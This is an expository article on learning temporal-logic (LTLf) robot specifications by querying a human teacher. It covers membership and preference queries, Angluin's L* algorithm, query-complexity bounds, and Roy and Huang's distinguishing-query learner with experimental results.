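# Learning temporal-logic specifications by asking people to judge and compare behaviours

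## What is a temporal-logic specification, and what can a person be asked about it?

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that separates acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones by what happens in them and in what order. Engineers use such formulas to verify software, monitor running systems and plan what robots do. Writing one takes some training in logic, which most people who live with a robot do not have. The owner of a small delivery robot can watch a recording of it at work and tell at once whether it did its job, but stating the rule behind that verdict is harder. For example, "It should deliver what it picks up" does not settle whether the robot may sit idle all afternoon, or deliver one parcel, pick up another and stop. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) starts from a similar robot, whose user knows the intended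 behaviour but cannot write it in temporal logic. Its learner is an algorithm that questions a teacher, here the owner, and tries to recover the target, which is the formula that the teacher's answers follow.

### Traces and formulas

An algorithm cannot work on a recording directly, so somebody first chooses a set of propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. The delivery robot needs only two propositions, p for "the robot picks up a parcel" and d for "the robot delivers a parcel". A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. The trace p;d;p records a pickup, a delivery and another pickup. A step can also contain both propositions or be empty, so there are four possible steps and 4ⁿ traces of length n.

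The choice of propositions limits what a specification can describe. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives as examples the robot being in the lab, a cup being on the table, and the robot keeping a safe distance from a human. If no proposition records how roughly the delivery robot puts a parcel down, a careful delivery and a careless one produce the same trace and so satisfy the same formulas. The meaning of "at the next step" also depends on how the trace is divided into steps. Tumova and colleagues describe traces that gain a step only when some proposition changes, and traces that sample the robot at fixed intervals.

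Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic to the analysis of computer programs. An operating system is not supposed to halt, so nobody can judge it by comparing its input with its final output. Pnueli stated properties of the whole run instead: invariance, where something holds throughout, and eventuality, as when every request for a resource eventually gets a response. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, describes runs that never end. A delivery round does end. The version of the logic for finite traces is LTLf, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave the standard account of it in 2013. Its formulas follow a short grammar, in which a stands for any proposition:

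φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are the ordinary "not" and "and". The rest of the meaning comes from saying when a formula holds at step i of a trace:

- a holds at i if step i lists a.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if there is a step i+1 and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some step j, at i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

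A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The two abbreviations used most in practice are F φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F ¬φ. Both include the current step, so a robot that delivers now has satisfied F d.

Some formulas have surprising meanings on finite traces because these traces end. At the last step X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step, so G(p → X d) is false on every trace that ends with a pickup. On an endless run, GF kitchen requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that the robot be in the kitchen at the last step, and FG kitchen is equivalent. De Giacomo and Vardi exclude the trace with no steps, while Roy and Huang allow it. In the examples below, every trace has at least one step, and a recording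 in which the robot does nothing is a trace of one or more empty steps.

### Four readings of one instruction

Suppose the owner's "it should deliver what it picks up" could mean any of four things:

- H1 = F d. The robot makes a delivery at some point.
- H2 = G(p → F d). Every pickup has a delivery at the same step or later.
- H3 = F(p ∧ F d). At least one pickup has a delivery at the same step or later.
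- H4 = H1 ∧ H2. The robot makes a delivery, and no pickup goes without one.

Four short traces are enough to show that these are four different rules.

| Trace | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p;d;p | true | false | true | false |
| d | true | true | false | true |
| one empty step | false | true | false | false |
| d;p | true | false | false | false |

On p;d;p the second pickup has no delivery after it, so H2 is false, and therefore H4 is too. H3 is true because it needs only one pickup with a later delivery, and the first pickup has one. The single delivery d and the empty step both satisfy H2 because they contain no pickup for the rule to apply to. Logicians find this unremarkable, but an owner may well not have thought about it.

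None of the four formulas requires a separate delivery for each pickup. All four are true on p;p;d, where one delivery serves for both pickups. The target formula in Roy and Huang's own example, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), is stricter. It requires a delivery after each pickup with no other pickup in between, so it is false on p;p;d. The delivery must also come at a later step than the pickup, whereas H2 allows both in the same step.

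### The same rule as a machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can also represent a set of traces. A DFA has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and possible step. It reads a trace one step at a time and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state.

The machine for H2 needs only two states, "clear" and "owing". It starts in "clear", which is also the accepting state. A step that contains d leads to "clear", a step that contains p without d leads to "owing", and an empty step changes nothing. On p;d;p the machine goes to "owing", then to "clear", then back to "owing", and rejects. The machine for H4 has the same states, transitions and accepting state, but starts in "owing". So H2 and H4 differ only on behaviours in which the robot neither picks up nor delivers anything, which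 is not obvious from the formulas, and only a question about such a behaviour can separate them.

Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. In the worst case, the size of this DFA is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) notes. But some sets of traces can be recognised by a DFA and not expressed by any LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the set of all traces of even length as an example. Learners that search among automata therefore search a richer class than those that search among formulas.

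Requirements about quantities need a different logic, such as signal temporal logic (STL). STL replaces propositions with thresholds on real-valued signals, such as the distance to an obstacle, and adds time limits to the operators, so a formula can require a robot to reach the charger within ten minutes. Each STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures by what margin a signal satisfies it. For the rule "always stay within range of the wifi router", Tumova and colleagues use the margin when the robot is furthest from the router, so robustness is negative if the robot ever leaves the range.

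### Questions a teacher can answer

The theory of learning by asking goes back to *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987), which introduced the L* algorithm for learning automata. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) then defined a family of queries and illustrated them with poker, where the learner has to work out which hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a general rule, such as that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher either confirms that the rule is exactly right or gives a pair of hands on which it fails. Angluin calls a teacher who can answer both kinds of query "minimally adequate".

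For the delivery robot, a membership query is "is p;d;p acceptable?", which the owner can answer after watching the round. An equivalence query is "is F d exactly your rule?" An owner whose rule is H4 should say no and give a trace such as d;p, which F d accepts and H4 rejects. The owner must read the formula correctly, which people often fail to do, and then search an unlimited number of traces for one that it classifies wrongly. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested instead drawing examples at random, having the expert classify them, and using any disagreement with the current description as the counterexample. Roy and Huang don't use equivalence queries for the same reason.

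Membership queries require someone to make the example, which can be difficult in practice. Angluin describes a system learning to recognise tumours, which would have to generate a convincing X-ray for a doctor to judge. Similarly, a system learning a robot's specification has to turn d;p into something the owner can watch, but a delivery with no earlier pickup may be physically impossible. Roy and Huang's method can restrict the questions to traces that the robot's environment allows.

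Preference queries came much later in this line of work. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025), the learner can show the teacher two traces and ask which one they prefer. The formal version allows four answers: the first, the second, equally good, or not comparable. Shah and colleagues added this query because they read earlier studies as showing that people like comparing better than labelling and make fewer mistakes at it.

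A comparison alone does not show whether either trace is acceptable, since an owner may prefer p;d;p to a lone p and still object to both. To draw any conclusion about the target, Shah and colleagues assume a membership-respecting preference, an order in which no unacceptable trace ranks at or above an acceptable one. If the owner then prefers d to p;d;p, the learner can discard H3, which accepts p;d;p and rejects d, but must keep the other three candidates.

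### Fixed examples and chosen questions

A learner can also work without asking questions, using traces that somebody has already sorted into good and bad. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, call this passive learning, and gave the first algorithm that could find an LTL formula of any shape from examples without a template. The algorithm looks for a formula of size one that fits all the examples, then of size two, and so on, using a solver for propositional logic for each search. It starts with small formulas because, with no limit on size, there is always a formula that merely lists the differences between the good traces and the bad ones, and such a formula is of little use on a new trace.

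A small formula can still be wrong. If such a learner is given p;d as a good trace and p as a bad one, F d and X d tie for the smallest formula, but X d requires a delivery at exactly the second step. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, using a robot that moves between regions A and B and should keep out of a dangerous region R. From one good trace (A, then B from there on) and one bad trace (B, then R from there on), a learner may conclude that the robot must start in A and then stay in B for ever, a formula that fits both examples but does not include R.

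More examples do not help us choose between the candidates if all the candidates agree on them. H1 to H4 all accept any trace that has at least one pickup and whose last delivery comes after its last pickup, and all reject any trace with a pickup and no delivery. So all four would perfectly fit a log of thousands of successful rounds and thousands that failed outright.

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which questions to ask. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of specifications it considers, and tracks the version space, the members of that class that agree with every answer so far. It then looks for a distinguishing trace, one that some remaining candidate accepts and another rejects. With H1 to H4 as the class, the learner can identify the specification in two questions. It might first ask about p;d;p. If the answer is yes, H1 and H3 remain, and a question about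 d decides between them. If the answer is no, H2 and H4 remain, and a question about the idle robot decides between them.

That answer can be right only if the hypothesis class contains the owner's real rule. Suppose the real rule is the stricter one from Roy and Huang, which forbids a second pickup before a delivery. The owner's verdicts on all four traces in the table still match H2, so the learner returns H2 with no sign of error. The mistake can show only on a round in which the robot picks up two parcels in a row, or makes a pickup and a delivery in the same step.

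### Why a formula and not a reward

The more familiar way to tell a learning robot what to do is to give it a numerical reward, which it tries to maximize over time. In the usual, Markovian form, the reward at each moment depends only on the robot's current situation and action. Shah and colleagues use a task that this form handles badly, in which a robot that has crossed a water tile must visit a drying tile before recharging. Whether the robot may recharge depends on where it has been. A designer could add "wet" to the description of the situation, but would have to know beforehand that wetness matters. The states of a DFA can record the relevant history, and a learner can find those states from people's answers.

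Formulas can also be combined so that both must hold. In the same example, the robot has a built-in rule to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It learns the drying rule from its user and joins the two with "and", just as H4 joins H1 and H2. Adding two rewards doesn't ensure that both goals are met, because a large enough gain on one can make up for failure on the other.

Machines can also check a formula. Given a specification and a model of the robot and its surroundings, synthesis algorithms construct behaviour that provably satisfies the specification. Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind such proofs are often wrong in real deployments. Even with a perfect model, the proof shows only that the behaviour satisfies the formula, not that it matches the owner's intention. For example, a robot that provably satisfies H1 may deliver one parcel and keep all the others.

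## How many questions does it take to identify a specification?

People tire of answering questions, so it matters how many a learner has to ask. A learner that asks k yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If the hypothesis class contains more than 2ᵏ inequivalent candidates, at least two of them produce the same sequence, and the learner cannot tell which of them is the target. This is true even if each question depends on the earlier answers, because the same answers lead to the same next question. Identifying one of N inequivalent candidates therefore takes at least ⌈log₂ N⌉ answers in the worst case.

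Distinguishing the four readings of "it should deliver what it picks up" takes at least two questions, so the learner that opened with p;d;p and finished in two could not have done better. A learner that starts with d may need three, because a yes answer rules out only H3.

This limit looks encouraging because logarithms grow slowly. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) show that at most (4s + 20)ᵐ formulas of size m can be built from X, F, G, "and", "or" and names for the possible steps. Here s is the number of possible steps, and the size counts every operator and name. The delivery robot has four possible steps, so each extra symbol adds at most log₂ 36, or about 5.2, questions to the limit. If every question halved the remaining candidates, 37 questions would identify any formula of size seven.

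Automata are more numerous. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) gives the number of DFAs with n states and s possible steps as n·2ⁿ⁻¹·n⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾ⁿ. For ten states and four possible steps, the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 112.

### When a "no" removes only one candidate

Halving the remaining candidates requires a trace that about half of them accept, and such a trace may not exist. Suppose the owner wants deliveries in a fixed pattern over the first k steps. With k = 3, one such rule is d ∧ X(¬d ∧ X d), which means a delivery, then a step without one, then another delivery. There are 2ᵏ patterns, each with its own formula, and no trace satisfies two of them. A "yes" identifies the target, but a "no" removes at most one candidate. In the worst case, every answer is "no" until one candidate is left, which takes 2ᵏ − 1 membership queries. For k = 10 that is 1,023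 questions, although log₂ N is only 10. Each extra step doubles the number of candidates but adds only three symbols to the formula.

Guessing the combination of a lock poses the same problem. Angluin proved the bound by imagining an opponent who has not settled on a target and answers "no" as long as some candidate still fits all the answers. Equivalence queries do not help if each proposal must be one of the candidates, because the opponent can return the proposed combination as the counterexample, which rules out only that combination.

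A learner that may propose any set of traces can avoid this problem. If it proposes that no trace is acceptable, the teacher has to reply with an acceptable one, which reveals the pattern. In Angluin's general version of this strategy, a majority vote, the learner proposes the set of traces that more than half of the remaining candidates accept. Any counterexample then removes at least half of the candidates, so about log₂ N proposals are enough. But a direct implementation has to list every remaining candidate, which Angluin calls infeasible for most domains, and the teacher has to judge a set of traces that may have no short description.

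Accepting an approximate answer also makes the problem easy, but the answer can be useless. Angluin shows that a learner can then learn from a number of random labelled examples that grows only linearly with the length of the pattern. If the right pattern does not appear among them, the learner returns another pattern that has not appeared either. That answer is correct on nearly every trace, because nearly every trace is unacceptable, but a robot that followed it would never do what the owner wants.

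The patterns are just as hard for a learner of automata. A DFA can check a k-step pattern with k + 2 states, one for each number of steps matched so far (zero to k) and one for failure. A learner that uses only membership queries can therefore need exponentially many of them in the number of states, even if it knows that number. Results of this kind for DFAs go back to Angluin's *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (1981). Without a limit on the number of states, no finite number of membership queries is enough, because infinitely many inequivalent DFAs agree with any finite set of answers.

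### How L* learns an automaton

Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, avoids the exponential count by combining membership and equivalence queries. As Fisman reports, neither kind alone is enough to learn DFAs in polynomial time.

A history is the part of a trace that has already happened. Two histories can share a state if no continuation makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest DFA has exactly one state for each class of histories that can share a state, so L* looks for these classes.

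As a small example, suppose L* is learning the stricter delivery rule, which forbids a second pickup before a delivery, and every step is either a pickup or a delivery. L* records the answers in an observation table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the owner's verdict on that history followed by that continuation.

1. The learner starts with the history that has no steps and a single column, "then nothing". It asks about the trace with no steps (acceptable, since no parcel is waiting), about p (unacceptable) and about d (acceptable).
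2. It checks whether the table is closed, meaning that every one-step extension of a chosen history has the same row as some chosen history. The row for p is new, so the learner adds p to the chosen histories and asks about p;p (unacceptable) and p;d (acceptable). The table is now closed.
3. It reads off a DFA with one state for each distinct row among the chosen histories. This DFA has two states and is the machine for H2. The learner proposes it in an equivalence query.
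4. The owner says no and gives p;p;d, which H2 accepts and the stricter rule rejects. The learner adds this trace and all its beginnings to the chosen histories.
5. It checks whether the table is consistent, meaning that chosen histories with equal rows still have equal rows after any further step. The histories p and p;p have equal rows, but p;d is acceptable and p;p;d is not. So the continuation d tells the two histories apart, and the learner adds it as a column.
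6. It fills in the new entries, finds the table closed and consistent, and proposes a DFA with three states. The owner confirms it.

The final table looks like this, with the chosen histories in the first four rows:

| History | then nothing | then d |
|---|---|---|
| no steps | yes | yes |
| p | no | yes |
| p;p | no | no |
| p;p;d | no | no |
| d | yes | yes |
| p;d | yes | yes |
| p;p;p | no | no |
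| p;p;d;p | no | no |
| p;p;d;d | no | no |

The three distinct rows are the three states: nothing outstanding, one parcel waiting, and rule broken for good. The whole run takes 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

The number of questions stays polynomial because the table's size is limited. If the smallest DFA for the target has n states, the table never has more than n distinct rows. Every repair of closedness or consistency adds a distinct row, and so does every counterexample once the learner has processed it. There are therefore at most n − 1 counterexamples and at most n columns. If the longest counterexample has c steps, the learner chooses at most n + c(n − 1) histories. With s possible steps, the table has at most (s + 1)·(n + c(n − 1))·n entries. In the example, this bound is 81, and the learner asked 13 questions.

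The equivalence queries supply information that could take many membership queries to find. On a ten-step delivery pattern, L*'s first membership queries all return rejections, so it proposes a machine that rejects everything. The teacher's counterexample then contains the whole pattern, which the learner might have needed 1,023 guesses to find. The polynomial query count therefore excludes the teacher's work of finding counterexamples.

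*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) implements L* in a language that also checks proofs, and proves which guarantee depends on which part of the teacher's job. If every counterexample is genuine, the algorithm stops, and its DFA is never larger than the smallest one for the target. The DFA is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher also never confirms a wrong proposal. An owner who carelessly approves the first proposal in the example gets H2, which has two states instead of three and lets the robot collect two parcels in a row.

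### Getting more from each answer

A teacher can also reduce the number of questions by giving more information than a yes or a no. Many programs that read structured input report whether a rejected input could still become valid if more text followed. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, build a variant of L* that uses this information, and prove that it always uses fewer questions than L* when some inputs cannot be made valid by adding text.

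An owner could draw the same distinction by answering that a lone p is unacceptable so far, while p;p is unacceptable whatever comes next. With answers like these, a learner can separate the two histories without a counterexample, and five questions about short traces would be enough to make the first proposal correct. These questions would be harder to answer, because the owner would have to think about possible futures as well as the recording.

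The teacher can also state some facts at the start. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), Fica and Otop give the learner rules about which traces must receive the same verdict. For example, an owner might state that idle steps never matter once the robot has done something. The learner can then work out some answers without asking, and it needed substantially fewer questions in their experiments. They turned to advice because even an improved L* needs enough information to single out one of exponentially many minimal DFAs, which limits how many questions it can save. However, wrong advice can prevent the learner from ever finding the target.

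### Why short formulas are a different problem

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, so one could run L* to learn the DFA and then try to turn it into a formula. But the number of questions L* needs is polynomial in the size of the automaton, and even a short formula can have a very large automaton.

The rule that the robot must make a delivery at the tenth step from the end can be written as F(d ∧ X⁹ ¬X true), where X⁹ stands for nine X operators in a row and ¬X true holds only at the last step. This formula has 15 symbols. A DFA reads the trace from the front, without information about when it will end, so its state must record which of the last ten steps contained a delivery, and this takes at least 2¹⁰ states. If two ten-step histories differ at step i, adding i − 1 idle steps to both makes step i the tenth from the end, so one trace is acceptable and the other is not. The two histories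 therefore need different states, and L* needs over a thousand rows.

The log₂ N limit for formulas of this size is far lower. These formulas use at most ten symbols (p, d, true and seven operators), so the counting argument used by Mascle and colleagues gives at most 40¹⁵ formulas, and log₂ 40¹⁵ is about 80. The gap is wider in the worst case, because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

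Some kinds of automata are much more compact than DFAs. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, so it needs only about ten states to check the tenth step from the end. But as Fisman explains, the states of nondeterministic automata generally do not match the classes of histories that L* finds. Variants of L* exist for restricted kinds of compact automata whose states do match.

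Formulas lack this match too. Roy and Huang cite the looser link between behaviour and structure as a reason to study active learning of formulas separately. Two differing rows in an observation table show that the DFA needs another state, but nothing comparable shows that a formula needs another U, or where to put it.

### Formulas that membership queries can identify

For some kinds of formulas, a polynomial number of membership queries is enough. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022) studies formulas without negation, mainly chains, in which some facts hold now, others hold at the next step or later, and so on. H1 and H3 are chains, but H2 and H4 are not because they rule out a pickup that has no delivery after it.

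The learning method removes facts from a trace. For example, the target F(p ∧ X F d) requires a pickup and then a delivery at some later step. Here, pd stands for a step with both a pickup and a delivery.

The learner first asks about traces in which every proposition is true at every step. With p for pickup and d for delivery, the trace pd is too short, but pd;pd is acceptable. The learner then takes pd;pd;pd and removes one proposition at a time from a single step, keeping each removal that leaves the trace acceptable. After six questions, the trace is an empty step, then p, then d. The number of removals to try stays small because it is at most the number of propositions times the length of the trace. The learner next inserts idle steps to find out whether the delivery must come immediately after the pickup.

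The delivery patterns that made membership queries fail cannot arise in a chain without negation, because adding facts never makes an acceptable trace unacceptable. A long enough trace in which every fact holds at every step is therefore always acceptable, so the learner needs almost no questions to find its first good example and then only has to simplify it. A rule that forbids a delivery at some step removes this advantage, and many rules that people want robots to follow forbid something.

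Fortin and colleagues prove that a learner can identify every chain built from "next" and "strictly later" in polynomial time, using only membership queries. If "later" may include the current step, as F does, some chains cannot be identified with any finite number of these queries. An example is F(p ∧ d), which requires a pickup and a delivery in the same step. A rival rule requires alternating pickups and deliveries, each at the same step as the previous event or later. Any trace that satisfies F(p ∧ d) also satisfies the rival, because a single step can serve for the whole alternation. A trace that satisfies only the rival needs a separate step for each event, so a long enough alternation agrees with F(p ∧ d) on every trace the learner has asked about. If the learner knows the target's size in advance, polynomial time is again enough.

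Joining several chains with "and" can make the number of examples needed exponential again. In one construction by Fortin and colleagues, the target consists of n chains over n events. The learner must rule out that the target also requires the events to occur in a particular order, and each acceptable trace eliminates at most one of the n! possible orders. With ten events, the events appear 900 times in the target, and the learner needs over 3.6 million acceptable traces to be certain. Another construction uses only four propositions and two chains, and still needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ acceptable traces for a target whose length is proportional to n. Both constructions join chains of unequal length or structure in ways that few people would choose. For simple formulas such as F p ∧ F d, in which the chains have equal length and each step contains a single fact, a polynomial number of examples distinguishes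 the target from others with chains of equal length.

### Few questions, long computations

A learner can ask few questions and still need a lot of computing time to choose them or to find a formula that fits the answers. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology* (2023) analyses questions and computing time separately. It extends the results on chains to learners that have background knowledge, such as the fact that every parcel is an object. For several classes of formulas, the total size of the examples that the learner shows the teacher is polynomial. For some of these classes, the learner also runs in polynomial time, but only if certain reasoning steps with the background knowledge can be done in polynomial time.

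The computational difficulty is clearest in passive learning, where the task is to find the smallest formula that fits a fixed set of labels. Gold showed in 1978 that the corresponding task for DFAs is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, began the same study for temporal logic and found three fragments for which the task is NP-complete.

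Suppose a robot's log contains many good rounds, each with visits to a few rooms, and one bad round with no visits. A learner that uses only F and "or" looks for the shortest formula of the form F(room 1 ∨ room 4 ∨ …) that includes at least one room from each good round. Finding the fewest rooms that cover all the good rounds is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Mascle and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that learning in this fragment is hard when the number of rooms can grow; it is easy when the number is fixed.

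Their full classification covers every combination of F, G, X, "and" and "or", without negation. For a fixed set of possible steps, the problem is polynomial if the fragment contains none of four pairs: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", and G with "or". For every other fragment it is NP-complete, even with two or three possible steps. The polynomial fragments can express little of practical interest. For example, H3 needs F with "and", and H2, which is equivalent to G(¬p ∨ F d), needs G with "or" as well as negation. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-complete for full LTL too.

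These results are consistent with the polynomial-time method for chains, even though H3 is a chain and belongs to an NP-complete fragment, because the two learners face different tasks. An active learner chooses traces that reveal the formula, and the target is guaranteed to be in its class. A passive learner must work with whatever traces it receives, including ones that encode a hitting set problem. Choosing the questions can therefore reduce computing time as well as the teacher's effort.

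For the general case, the remaining option is to search through formulas by size. Mascle and colleagues describe a simple algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number and length of the traces but exponential in the size of the formula, which is practical for small formulas. In the experiments by Roy and Huang, whose learner searches this way, targets of size seven took about 21 labels on average from a simulated teacher, and the learner generated 3.9 million formulas per run. The base-2 logarithm of 3.9 million is about 22, so the number of labels was close to what repeated halving would give, although many of the generated formulas are equivalent and the true lower limit is smaller. The guarantee for this learner is much weaker. It may need up to N − 1 chosen questions for N inequivalent candidates, and the delivery patterns show that no learner restricted to membership queries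 can improve on this for every class.

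## How does a learner find a formula from acceptability judgements alone?

Roy and Huang's learner needs only answers to membership queries. It compares its current hypothesis with one rival from the version space at a time and asks about a trace that distinguishes them, so either answer contradicts one of the two.

A full run has five steps:

1. The teacher labels a few starting traces, which may be random.
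2. The learner lists formulas in order of size and keeps those that agree with every label so far. The smallest one becomes the hypothesis.
3. The learner picks a rival and searches for a distinguishing trace. If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
4. If there is one, the teacher labels it. The learner then deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
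5. Once every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis, the learner adds the formulas of the next size and continues, up to a fixed size limit.

For example, suppose the learner must choose among the four readings of "it should deliver what it picks up". The owner's real rule is H4 (the robot makes a delivery, and no pickup goes without one), and the owner has already accepted p;d, which fits all four readings. The learner starts with the shortest reading, F d, and compares it first with H2. H2 accepts a single idle step and F d does not. The owner rejects the idle step, which rules out H2. Next, F d accepts d and H3 does not. The owner accepts d, which rules out H3. Finally, F d accepts d;p and H4 does not. The owner rejects d;p, which rules out F d and leaves H4.

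This took one more question than starting with p;d;p would have. Comparing a pair is only guaranteed to eliminate one candidate, and in this example each answer eliminated exactly one.

### Why the method ends with the right formula

Roy and Huang prove that the learner finds a formula equivalent to the target after at most N − 1 questions beyond the starting labels, where N is the number of inequivalent formulas in the class.

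To see why, we can sort the formulas into N groups of equivalent formulas. Each question separates the hypothesis from a rival, so the answer contradicts one of them and eliminates its whole group. The teacher's answers follow the target, so they never eliminate the target's group. After N − 1 questions, only the target's group can remain. The learner also cannot stop too early, because as long as the hypothesis is not equivalent to the target, the target is still available as a rival and some trace separates the two.

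The proof assumes that the target is in the class, and so is no larger than the size limit. It also assumes that the learner compares the hypothesis with every remaining rival, that its search for distinguishing traces never stops early, and that every label is correct. If the owner in the example mistakenly accepts d;p, the learner permanently deletes H4 and returns F d.

The bound has little practical use when the class contains millions of formulas. A label usually rules out many candidates at once, and only experiments can show how many.

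### Finding a trace on which two formulas differ

The learner first searches a fixed pool of up to 5,000 short traces for one that separates the two formulas. If it finds none, it uses formula progression, a technique from planning research. Progression reads a trace one step at a time and, after each step, rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

For "until", the rewriting follows from the meaning of the operator. After one step, φ U ψ becomes true if that step settles ψ. If the step satisfies φ but not ψ, the formula stays as it was, and if the step satisfies neither, it becomes false. (When φ and ψ themselves contain temporal operators, the learner rewrites them too and combines the results.)

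Roy and Huang illustrate this with the formulas a U b and F b. Suppose a means "the robot is on a dry tile" and b means "the robot is at the charger". Then a U b requires the robot to stay on dry tiles until it reaches the charger, while F b requires only that it eventually get there.

| Step the robot takes | a U b becomes | F b becomes |
|---|---|---|
| dry tile, no charger | a U b | F b |
| wet tile, no charger | false | F b |
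| charger | true | true |

The learner searches over pairs of rewritten formulas, trying shorter traces first. It starts with the pair (a U b, F b). If the trace ended here, neither formula would hold. A dry step leads back to the same pair, which the learner need not examine again. A step at the charger makes both formulas true, after which no continuation can separate them. A wet step leads to (false, F b), and the trace still satisfies neither formula. If the next step is at the charger, the pair becomes (false, true), so a wet tile followed by the charger distinguishes the two formulas.

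Because the search checks traces in order of length, it finds a shortest trace that distinguishes the two formulas, which also keeps the recording short for the owner. If the search runs out of new pairs, the formulas are equivalent. The search always finishes because the learner stores the rewritten formulas in a normal form that allows only finitely many of them, but in the worst case it visits a doubly exponential number of pairs. When a model of the robot's surroundings is available, the learner can restrict the search to the moves it allows.

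The alternative is to turn both formulas into DFAs and look for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. In 100 test runs, this produced the same questions and took at most 13% longer. The choice matters little because the pool of short traces already settles most comparisons.

### Listing the candidates

To build the version space, the learner starts with the propositions and their negations and combines smaller formulas into larger ones. A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions in it, with a negated proposition counted as one. For example, joining two formulas of size two with "and" gives a formula of size five. The learner skips some obvious duplicates, such as FFφ, which means the same as Fφ. It keeps all the other smaller formulas in memory, even those that disagree with the labels, because a larger formula that agrees with the labels may contain them. For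 example, the formula d disagrees with an owner who accepts p;d, but F d does not.

The older approach, which Neider and Gavran introduced, searches for a formula with a solver for propositional logic (a SAT solver). Some true-or-false variables record which operator stands at each position in the formula and which parts it applies to. Others record whether each part holds at each step of each labelled trace. Constraints link the two sets of variables and require the whole formula to match the labels, so any solution gives a consistent formula. To get a different formula, the learner adds a constraint that rules out the solution just found.

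In Roy and Huang's tests on targets of size seven, their learner took 8.8 seconds on average with enumeration and 22.4 seconds with the solver. The solver is slow because each formula corresponds to many solutions, one for each way of numbering its parts, and the learner has to forbid them all to guarantee its answer. When they raised the size limit to nine for these targets, only two of eight solver runs finished within ten minutes, and with a limit of ten, none did. Yet in all 16 of these runs the solver's hypothesis was already equivalent to the target. The remaining time went into ruling out alternatives, so a user who didn't need the guarantee could have stopped much earlier.

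The solver's advantage is that it uses less memory. At a size limit of nine, one enumeration run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes, whereas the solver needed about 0.6 gigabytes. H4, as written in the table of four readings, has size eight, so even ordinary rules can require a limit close to this.

### What the experiments found

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with a program as the teacher. Twenty of the targets used three propositions, and for these the learner could ask about any trace. These targets include common patterns such as G(a → F b), the same form as H2, and F(a ∧ F b), the same form as H3. The other 16 came from four small simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two puzzles with a key and a locked door), where the learner could ask only about traces that can happen in the given environment. Roy and Huang ran the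 learner five times on each target, with different random starting traces, for a total of 100 free-trace runs and 80 environment runs.

When the learner compared all rivals, every run succeeded. It used an average of 16.2 labels on free traces and 12.5 in the environments, including the labels for the starting traces. In the environments, success means the formula agrees with the target on every trace that can occur there, which is weaker than full equivalence.

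The success rate confirms that the implementation does what the theorem says, since the targets were all in the class and the simulated teacher made no mistakes. The number of labels is the more informative result. It grows slowly with the size of the target, as the free-trace runs show:

| Size of target | Labels (mean) | Labels (range) | Formulas generated (mean) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
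| 2 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 55,800 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 536,000 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 3,944,000 | 7.94 |

From size five to size six, the number of formulas grows almost tenfold but the number of labels grows by only about three, which is again close to what repeated halving would need. Computing time, however, grows with the number of formulas. With a patient owner and an ordinary computer, the computer is likely to run out of memory before the owner tires of labelling.

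These averages include ten random starting traces, so on free traces the learner chose only about six questions itself, and almost none for the smallest targets. In the environments, targets of size two took only 8.7 labels on average, so the ten starting traces must sometimes have contained repeats. Roy and Huang's figure of 2.5 questions beyond the starting traces therefore probably understates how many the learner chose in the environments.

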